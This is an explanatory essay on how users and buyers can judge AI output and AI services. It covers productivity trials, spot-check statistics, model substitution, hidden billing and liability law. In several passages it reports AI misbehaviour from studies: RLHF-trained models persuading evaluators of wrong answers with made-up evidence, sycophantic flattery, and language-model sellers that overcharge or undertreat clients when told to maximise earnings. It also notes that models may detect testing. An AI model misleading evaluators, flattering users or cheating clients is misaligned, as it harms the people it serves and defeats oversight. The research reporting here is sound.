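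Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. They spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output, and accepted less than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. A developer could reasonably accept slower work because it is easier, but she should know that it is slower.

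The slowdown was measured only on large, mature projects that the developers already knew well, and Becker and colleagues found evidence that both facts contributed to it. With only 16 developers, the estimate was also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent more time.

Later tools probably did better. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals ranged from a clear speedup to a 9 per cent slowdown, and METR considered the data unreliable. Some developers stayed out of the study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks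 because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR thinks it probably understated the benefit.

The second experiment also offers some evidence that developers can tell where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a time saving of 12 per cent on jobs where developers had predicted a large gain, compared with 6 per cent overall. The same missing jobs could have distorted these figures, but the results suggest that developers' forecasts are better for choosing which jobs to give an AI than for estimating the total time saved.

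Most evidence on how much AI helps people at work still comes from their own reports. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

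METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. However, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared people's estimates with measured results for the same people and tasks. Nobody knows whether users of newer tools misjudge their gains by as much.

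How much AI seems to help may also differ from how much it measurably helps because the two can refer to different things. In informal polls at the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. It considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company equally. Outsiders have to trust METR on much of this, because *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

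A newer design does not ask people to estimate anything. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. The pilot compared two models on one task, so it does not show how either compares with working without AI.

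A user can use the method from the first trial on her own work. She lists twenty similar jobs, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and records how long each takes, including checking and corrections. With twenty jobs she can detect only a large difference, but her records are still better evidence than her impression of how long the work took.

### Answers trained to please

Developers of AI systems have a similar problem, because many train their models on people's judgments of answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. The developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers because they sound right, this training may teach the main model to produce answers that sound right even when they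 are wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. Evaluators had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, or ten minutes to check each program, which they could run and test.

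| Task and training | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less careful checking does not explain the higher approval. On the reading questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and made up more convincing evidence. On the programming questions, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

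Later work has cast doubt on the cause of this increase. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the rewards never received the passage. Training under these conditions can only teach a model to be persuasive, because the model cannot learn to answer correctly without that information.

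They repeated the training in one of the three settings, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But the 2024 experiment is now poor evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

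*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another experiment. After training on feedback, a model received the top satisfaction rating for more than 80 per cent of its answers. In a marketplace test, it also made more unverified claims, used more vague or empty language, and more often misled with literally true statements.

The first column of the table shows that people judged even the untrained models' answers poorly. The evaluators were experienced readers and programmers who earned more for correct verdicts, yet they approved between 30 and 47 per cent of the wrong answers. Three minutes is not long for a difficult passage, but many users spend less on an answer they intend to use.

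People may also have a weak grasp of their own verdicts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to choose between texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices for the opposite ones. People did not notice 91 per cent of the swaps. The texts were unfamiliar and nothing depended on the choice, so someone judging advice about her own tax return might well do better.

### Whether people prefer flattery

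An answer can also please a user by agreeing with her. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users, or supports their views when it should challenge them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than the alternatives. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity more.

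More recent work suggests that ordinary assistants already flatter about as much as users like. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and first measured how it behaved in standard tests:

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with a user's stated view | Accuracy when a user kept challenging it |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
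| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree and support the user | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version of the assistant. Another 198 people used it to improve emails they had written. Both studies also included a fourth version with milder instructions to be supportive. People found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the one with no instructions. The two flattering versions did not score significantly better than the one with no instructions.

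The policy questions had no correct answer and participants never saw the accuracy scores, so these ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so choosing the friendlier assistant did no measurable harm in this task. The danger is that users will treat their satisfaction as a sign of accuracy and then trust the assistant with questions that do have correct answers.

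Users can recognise heavy flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested responses that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, and participants noticed the increase. They rated neutral or mildly supportive responses higher in quality than critical ones, but their ratings fell once the praise became excessive. In most conditions, they did not find the most flattering responses the warmest. Mild agreement is probably the greater risk, because it raises ratings without looking like flattery.

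Customers who told German computer shops what they thought was wrong with their computers paid more when they guessed wrong, and a user of AI has a similar reason to keep her guess to herself. For example, she can ask what a clause in her lease means before saying what she hopes it means. If she objects to the answer and the assistant changes it, she has learned little unless it gives a reason she can check, because it may only be deferring to her.

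### How to do a spot-check

A user who asks for the same kind of answer many times does not have to check every one. For example, a property manager who uses AI to find the renewal dates in several thousand contracts can check a sample and estimate how many errors the rest contain.

The user should first decide what counts as an error, so that she does not excuse mistakes later. She then picks contracts at random from those she needs to process. It is best to read each contract and write down the date before looking at the AI's answer, because a confident answer may influence how she reads an ambiguous clause.

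If a share p of all the answers is wrong and she would recognise every error, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95 per cent upper limit, she finds the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 checks and no errors, the limit is 1 per cent. If the true error rate were higher, she would have had less than a one in twenty chance of seeing 300 correct answers in a row.

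But she may miss some errors. If she catches only a share d of them, the chance that a given answer is wrong and she notices is p × d. Putting this in place of p gives

p ≈ 3/(nd).

If a user misses half of an AI system's errors and finds none in 300 answers, she can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 2 per cent.

| Clean checks | Catches every error | Catches half | Catches 30% |
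|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |

The last column is realistic for some tasks. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study caught only about 30 per cent of the wrong answers from the model trained with the general reward model. If they had checked 300 answers and found no errors, the model's error rate could still have been more than 3 per cent.

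The property manager can estimate her d by asking a colleague to plant wrong dates in the sample. If she catches 10 out of 20, her best estimate is 0.5, but with so few planted errors the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.27. To be cautious, she should use the lower figure, which raises the limit from 2 to 3.7 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. If her colleague plants dates in the wrong century, she will catch them all and overestimate how well she checks.

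If she finds an error, the limit rises but the sample is still useful. She replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.7 for one visible error, or 6.3 for two. One error in 300 checks therefore gives a limit of about 1.6 per cent if she would have caught every error. She should not rewrite her instructions, draw another 300 and report only the clean sample. Even if the error rate stayed at 1 per cent, she would have about a 22 per cent chance of getting at least one clean sample in five attempts.

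### How a spot-check can mislead

The formula assumes that the sample represents all the answers the user relies on. Suppose nine in ten contracts are typed and the rest are handwritten, and the AI reads every typed contract correctly but gets a fifth of the handwritten ones wrong. The overall error rate is then 2 per cent. If the property manager checks only typed contracts because they are quicker to read, she will find no errors, however many she checks. She should sample the handwritten contracts separately, especially if a mistake in one would cost more.

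It also assumes that errors are independent. If the 300 contracts came from only ten landlords, and the AI either understood a landlord's standard form or misread it every time, checking all 300 would be more like making ten checks. Ten clean checks give a limit of about 26 per cent.

A sample of checked answers is a reliable guide to later ones only if the system and the questions stay similar. A provider may change the model behind a service without telling its users, and the property manager's old sample would then describe a system she no longer uses. Her questions can also change, and finding no errors in the AI's answers about renewal dates does not show that it can judge whether a contract is fair.

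The hardest assumption to test is that the checker would notice at least some errors of every kind that matters. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model may be misled in the same way as any other evaluator. If d is close to zero for some kind of error, the limit is useless. When a checker catches only one such error in a hundred, 300 clean checks are compatible with every answer being wrong. The value of d can easily be close to zero for omissions, because someone who checks every source in a summary and finds them all genuine has not looked for missing ones. A checker's d can also fall if she stops doing the work herself and loses the skill.

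Even a correct limit on the error rate applies only on average, so she can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is right. An error rate of 1 per cent allows 100 mistakes in 10,000 contracts. She might accept this for reminders that a colleague will look at again, but not for contracts where she would lose the building if she missed a date, so she should check each of those separately.

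### When checking costs as much as the work

Checking every answer makes sense only if it is quicker than doing the work. Suppose that a task takes T minutes by hand, that asking the AI takes a minutes and checking its answer takes c minutes, and that a share u of its answers turn out to be usable. When an answer is unusable, the user does the task herself. Her average time with AI is then a + c + (1 − u)T, which is less than T only if

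a + c < uT.

If a task would take the user an hour and 40 per cent of the AI's answers are usable, asking and checking together must take less than 24 minutes to save time on average. She saves an average of 14 minutes if they take 10, and loses 6 if they take 30, although she will still feel she has saved time whenever the AI gets the answer right.

An AI review of a research paper takes much longer to check than a program with a good test, which may take a few seconds. *The race to the bottom with AI tools* discusses three products that look for flaws in academic papers, one priced at about 50 dollars a review and another starting at 5. It argues that verifying such a review takes as long as reading and reviewing the paper from scratch. It therefore warns that bad reviews could drive good ones out of the market, as bad used cars do in Akerlof's model. The post discloses at the end that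 an AI system wrote the main text after 25 minutes of guidance from the post's author. The prices and product details therefore need checking, but readers can judge the argument themselves.

The argument is right about flaws that the review missed but too pessimistic about those it reports. Suppose that an editor would need six hours to review a paper properly. The AI raises ten objections, each pointing to a particular equation or table, and she can check each one in ten minutes, so she will know in less than two hours which are sound. She would need the full six hours to look for a fatal flaw that the AI missed, and she might miss it too. An AI review can therefore add to her own for little extra time, but a short list of objections is not a good reason to skip her own review.

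A journal that handles many papers can use one check for missed flaws to judge the AI's reviews of all of them, much as a magazine's test of a washing machine serves many buyers. Full human reviews of 1,000 papers would take 6,000 hours. The journal could instead pick 100 at random, have people review them fully without seeing the AI's comments, and then look for serious flaws that the AI had missed, which would take 600 hours. If it found none, it could conclude that the AI had probably missed a serious flaw in fewer than 3 per cent of papers, or 6 per cent if the human reviewers caught only half of the flaws the AI had missed. An author with one paper cannot save time this way, because she would still need a full human review of that paper.

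## Choosing and buying an AI service whose quality is hidden

A user who spot-checks an assistant's answers has already chosen that assistant, with little more to compare than price, speed and each seller's claims. She also has to trust the seller to keep supplying what she chose, because the service runs on the seller's computers and the seller can change it between one question and the next.

### Picking from a pool with poor systems in it

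Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how well people choose. Each of 330 participants answered 30 questions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Every question had two possible answers, and each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth ten pence. Participants could answer a question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 15 per cent. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own, based on earlier studies.

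Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the poor ones. A real system might similarly do well on a published test and badly on a customer's own cases. A smaller group, who always faced nine poor systems, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify the good one.

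These figures determine how often a system would be right, depending on what the participant knew when she picked it:

| Poor systems out of ten | Picked at random | Picked for its high score | Known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

With six poor systems, a typical participant would do better to delegate if she saw the scores, and to answer the questions herself if she didn't. With nine poor systems, she would do better to answer them herself even if she saw the scores.

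Participants delegated less when more of the systems were poor, but they did not adjust enough. Taken together, participants with and without scores delegated 60 per cent of decisions when three systems were poor, 48 per cent when six were, and 33 per cent when nine were. They overestimated the number of poor systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback hardly corrected these errors.

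The accuracy score did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. It raised their earnings by 36 coins per task when three systems were poor and by 24 when six were, which is roughly equal to one more correct answer in ten. This gain was enough to offset an increase in poor systems from three to six. With nine poor systems, the gain was only 8 coins, which could have been due to chance.

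Participants who could identify the good system earned 91 coins more per task than those who saw only names. But they gave it only about 58 per cent of their decisions and lost 147 coins on average by answering the rest themselves. They earned about as much as people who had only the accuracy score but faced three poor systems instead of nine. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident, liked to stay in control or still distrusted the AI, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

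The simulated systems differed from real ones. On a question with two answers, a system that is right 15 per cent of the time is quite useful, because doing the opposite is right 85 per cent of the time. A real system is more likely to be slightly worse than its rivals, which is harder to notice. The accuracy scores were also truthful, prices never changed, and participants could not check an answer before using it. The pool changed after every question, so nobody could stay with a system that had worked.

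Participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, so the systems were experience goods. Users who never find out would probably learn even less about which systems to trust.

### When the expert is a language model

The poor systems in that experiment made mistakes, but no seller profited from them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studied language models that could profit from cheating. The study used the same game and payoffs as Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory test. A solved problem is worth 10 to a client, and she earns 1.6 if she stays away. But everyone played only once, so sellers had no reputation to protect.

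In one version, people bought from other people. In another, they bought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, which Erlei had instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. The table gives average earnings per person:

| Safeguard | Client of a human | Human seller | Client of the model | Seller using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
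| Verifiability | 2.15 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Liability | 2.53 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 3.11 |

With no safeguard, the model gave every client the cheap treatment but charged 5, its price for the expensive one. The cheap treatment solved the problem half the time, so clients who bought only broke even on average and would have done better not to buy. Many people seem to have expected this. Between 44 and 50 per cent bought from a model, depending on which examples the model had seen, while 66 per cent bought from a human. The human sellers deserved more trust, since only about 30 per cent planned to cheat any of their four clients.

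When sellers were liable, the treatment was sure to work, and people were equally willing to buy from a human or an AI model. About 78 per cent bought. But the model charged 8 whatever the problem, so most of the gain went to the seller. After Erlei showed the model examples from markets made up entirely of AI systems, it charged 6, and clients earned more than they did from human sellers.

The model's behaviour also shows why a buyer should not rely on equal mark-ups. After being given 300 choices by human clients, the model set prices of 4 and 8 under verifiability, so it would earn 2 from either treatment. In theory, equal mark-ups remove a seller's incentive to provide the wrong treatment. At these prices, 67 per cent of clients bought, and the model gave all of them the cheaper treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so.

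A single sentence in the instructions could change how honest the model was. Erlei ran further markets in which copies of Claude acted as both sellers and clients. Without safeguards, sellers told to care only about fairness, or to maximise the total earnings of both sides, mostly chose the right treatment. But no client bought from them, because clients could not see these instructions and expected to be cheated.

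Under liability, sellers instructed to maximise total earnings overcharged in 92 per cent of the cases where they could. This was consistent with their instructions, because a false bill does not change the total. Sellers instructed to be fair charged the honest price 98 per cent of the time. An instruction that sounds generous may therefore allow overcharging.

Erlei then let human sellers decide whether a model should act for them, and most chose to use one. In some markets, sellers could also choose the model's instructions. With no safeguard, 80 per cent of clients bought when they could see which instructions a seller had chosen, compared with 66 per cent when they could not. Clients earned 2.9 instead of 1.7, and sellers also earned slightly more. The share of clients who chose a self-interested model fell from 53 to 11 per cent.

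But when sellers could use only a self-interested model, they earned 1.9 if its objective was hidden and 1.1 if clients could see it. Such sellers therefore have a reason not to disclose the objective. Disclosure worked in the experiment because Erlei guaranteed that each model received the instructions that clients saw. Outside the experiment, a company could publish one set of instructions and use another, and its customers would have no easy way to tell.

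### AI agents on both sides

A client might send an AI agent to deal with the seller's agent. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the agents dealt with each other only once and had no safeguard, clients bought only from sellers instructed to maximise total earnings, who charged very low prices. Under liability, every client bought.

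Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most clients started buying, but this did not make the sellers honest. The next table compares them with the humans in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment when there was no safeguard and clients could not recognise sellers:

| Seller | Undertreatment | Client's average earnings | Seller's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 1.21 | 2.36 |
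| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | Over 99% | 1.61 | 2.04 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own earnings | 100% | 2.50 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5.55 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise total earnings | 6% | 6.23 | −0.82 |

Clients of the self-interested model earned more than clients of humans because its prices were lower, although it undertreated everyone with a major problem. Honest models helped clients most, but their sellers made a loss. A business would not keep instructing its model to be honest for long unless it could also raise its prices. With verifiability, sellers instructed to be fair or to maximise total earnings did make small profits.

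When sellers had no stated objective, the market achieved only 9 per cent of the possible gains with verifiability, compared with 47 per cent without any safeguard. The client agents responded to low prices and ignored mark-ups, so they bought even when the prices gave sellers a reason to undertreat them. Letting clients recognise sellers raised clients' earnings when sellers had no stated objective, but when sellers were self-interested, clients earned about half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market.

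Both studies are weak evidence about how a current AI adviser would treat its users, because they used models that developers have since replaced and different wording might have changed the results. But a buyer who uses an agent to hire an expert would still be wise to check what the seller gains from each recommendation, since the agent may consider only the price.

### Whether the service runs the advertised model

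An AI company can cheat more simply, by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Business customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it text and receive its answers. They see only the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this kind of cheating model substitution. A provider could make it hard to detect by switching models on only some requests, chosen at random, or by evading the benchmarks customers use to test the model.

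The clearest evidence concerns resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, often more cheaply or in countries where the developers did not sell them. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models through each of three popular resellers and compared the answers with "fingerprints", which record how known models typically respond to certain questions. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed the comparison, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

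A customer who pays for an expensive model and gets a cheap one is overcharged, even if the cheap model answers her question correctly. If the cheap model gets the question wrong when the advertised model would have got it right, she is also undertreated. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have proved fraud. A matching fingerprint is strong evidence of substitution, but it cannot prove which model answered or that the reseller meant to deceive. An unstable connection can also make answers worse without any change of model.

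The researchers used developers' own services as the standard of comparison, so the results do not apply to them. Buying directly from a developer, or through a reseller that documents where it gets its models, at least avoids an unknown middleman and gives the customer someone to complain to. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

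An honest service can also look like a dishonest one. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose how random a model's answers are, how strongly to discourage repetition and what standing instructions to add, usually without documenting these choices. A customer who compares the service with her own copy of the model may therefore wrongly conclude that the provider has substituted another model. She can have such a copy only if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) looks for signs of substitution in commercial services whose inner workings customers cannot see, using summaries of the model's reasoning.

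### Paying for reasoning the buyer cannot see

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this text by the token, which is a word or part of a word. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), most major providers bill customers for all of the reasoning but show them only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. The hidden part is often most of the bill. *CoIn* (2025) reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

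Suppose a provider charges 10 dollars per million tokens, and a model uses 5,000 tokens to reason and 500 to answer. The customer should pay 5.5 cents. If the provider reports 8,000 reasoning tokens instead, she pays 8.5 cents, or 55 per cent more, for the same answer.

Billing for tokens that the model never produced would be overcharging. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) also describes something closer to overtreatment. A provider could add a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible, which would make the model produce extra tokens that the customer does not need. Showing her all the reasoning would expose a false count, but she would still have to judge whether the model needed so many steps. Similarly, a motorist whose mechanic shows her the old part still has to judge whether it needed replacing.

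*CoIn* proposes that an outside auditor check the count without publishing the hidden text. The auditor would use hashes, which are short codes computed from the text that make later changes detectable. The auditor would also test whether the reasoning was relevant to the answer. The provider would have to cooperate.

These papers show how a provider could inflate a bill, but they are not evidence that any provider does. A long chain of reasoning may mean only that the question was hard. Customers can compare what services charge to complete the same task, rather than their price per token, because a model with cheap tokens may use many more of them. Under a flat monthly subscription, the incentive is reversed because the provider pays for every extra token and saves money if the model reasons too little.

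### When nobody meant quality to fall

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) blamed three overlapping faults in the systems that ran the models. One fault sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first, but 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a bug in the software that prepares a model to run on its chips, interfered with the choice of the next word.

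The company's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Users' reports were confusing because different faults affected different models at different times. Some users repeatedly got bad answers because the system tended to send them back to the same faulty server, while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of high demand. Customers can't check this, but the faults it described look like accidents, since sending requests to the wrong servers or adding stray characters would save it little or nothing.

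In April 2026 Anthropic gave a similar explanation for complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. A bug had made the program keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning during a session. But the company had also deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, and had added an instruction to write less, which turned out to make the code worse.

For the customer, all of these cases resemble undertreatment, because she paid the usual price and got less than she needed. Only the reduction in reasoning resembles a seller's decision to provide less, and the company said its reason was speed rather than cost. A buyer therefore has reason to ask for regular testing, which might reveal a bug the seller has not noticed. Removing the seller's reason to cheat would not prevent such a bug. Anthropic's publication of these accounts does not show that its service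 is less reliable than its rivals', since a company that publishes nothing may have had the same problems.

### Testing the service more than once

A buyer can watch for such changes with a private test, a set of questions from her own work whose answers she already knows. She should run it when she chooses the service and regularly afterwards. She should use an ordinary account and mix the questions in with normal requests, because a provider who recognised them could make sure the best model answered them.

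How many questions she needs depends on how large a drop she wants to catch. Suppose that the model she chose gets 90 per cent of such questions right, and that the provider replaces it with one that gets 70 per cent. If she used about 60 new questions in each of two tests, one before the change and one after, she would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. (This assumes the usual statistical threshold, at which chance alone produces an apparent change one time in twenty.)

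If the provider uses the worse model for only one request in ten, the average falls 2 points, to 88 per cent, and she would need about 3,800 questions in each test to detect the drop. A fault that affects a tenth of requests is equally hard to find. She needs fewer questions if she asks the same ones each time, because some of the variation between tests comes from how hard the questions are. Even so, most buyers can run only enough questions to detect large changes.

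At the same threshold, testing weekly will also produce two or three false alarms a year, so she should repeat a surprising result before acting on it. She should also record the exact name of the model, the settings, the time taken and the number of tokens billed. If quality falls and the number of tokens halves, for example, the provider may have reduced the amount of reasoning.

A good test result is weak evidence of how good the service will be a month later. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller who passes their checks could change the model afterwards, and an honest provider's next update could introduce a fault.

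### Contracts and guarantees

A large customer can write some protections into its contract. It can require the provider to name the model version, give notice before replacing it, and keep the old version available long enough for the customer to compare the two. It can also ask for detailed bills, and for a refund if the model's score on an agreed test falls below a set level. A promise that the service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time does not cover any of this, because a service can give wrong answers while it is available.

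Someone with a monthly subscription can rarely negotiate such terms, but consumers in the European Union have some of them by law. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a digital service has to match its contract for as long as the contract lasts. If it does not, consumers can ask the supplier to fix it and, if that fails, get a price reduction or cancel. If a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the supplier generally has to warn them in advance and let them cancel. These rights still depend on someone noticing the change and on what the contract promised.

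Some sellers of customer-service AI charge only for the queries it resolves, which resembles the liability that worked well in laboratory experiments. The buyer then has to check carefully what the seller counts as resolved. Suppose 100 people contact a shop, and the AI solves the problems of 60 while another 20 give up. A seller who counts everyone who stops writing will bill for 80. The shop could call a random sample of those 80 to find out how many still had a problem.

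A better provider could also pay for a certificate of reliability. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), which has not been peer-reviewed, uses an economic model to show why this may not be worth the cost. Suppose that greater reliability makes a system worth 10 more to every user, but slower responses make it worth 2 less, and the provider spends 1 more per user to run it. If only 30 per cent of buyers understand the certificate, buyers on average value the system at only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 more. This just covers the extra running cost and leaves nothing to pay for developing or certifying the system. Yet once the system exists, each user would gain 7 from it, after subtracting both the loss from slower responses and the extra running cost.

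In this model, certification improves quality only if enough buyers understand it, while a minimum standard bans the less reliable system. Liability makes unreliable systems more expensive to sell, so it can work even when buyers do not understand the certificate. A ban makes most sense where every mistake is serious, but it would be too strict for a service that some people use for medical questions and others for birthday poems.

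### Insurance and legal liability

A business that uses AI can insure itself against some mistakes. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to offer cover developed by the company Armilla. The cover would help pay legal costs and damages if a customer sued a business because its AI tool had performed worse than expected. A single mistake would not be enough for a payout. Armilla's example was a chatbot that had once given correct information 95 per cent of the time but now did so only 85 per cent. The business therefore needs a record of how well the system worked at the start, which is another reason to test it before signing.

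A business's existing insurance may not cover harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

A customer misled by a company's AI may be able to recover the loss from that company. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. But this error was easy to prove, because the passenger had a screenshot and the airline had refused him the discount. Someone who never learns that an AI's advice was wrong has no reason to make a claim.

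The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make some claims easier and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date, so as of early October 2026 buyers cannot yet rely on it. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

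Under the revised directive, a person who claims that a product harmed her has to show that it was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her account is likely. A company remains responsible for defects introduced by updates it controls.

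But the directive concerns safety, so a product is not defective just because it works less well than the buyer hoped. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Its preamble adds that information is not itself a product, so courts may have to decide whether a dangerously wrong answer is a defect in the software or just bad information. A patient who was injured after following an AI system's medical advice might have a claim. A property manager who lost a building because the AI misread a renewal date could not claim under the directive, because her loss was purely financial. She would have to rely on her contract with the provider.

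## Judging the benchmarks, evaluators and auditors of AI systems

A buyer's own test may cover only a few dozen questions, so she will probably also look at what professional testers have found. Some of them publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Others examine new models for dangerous abilities, or check whether a developer keeps its safety promises. A buyer can ask of these testers what she would ask of any critic, starting with who pays them and what they measured. But an AI system may have been trained on a test's answers, and it may detect that it is being tested.

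### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of how well AI systems write software. Each task comes from a real problem that someone reported in an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden automatic tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because many tasks in the original were unfair. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

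Many flawed tasks still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious flaws.

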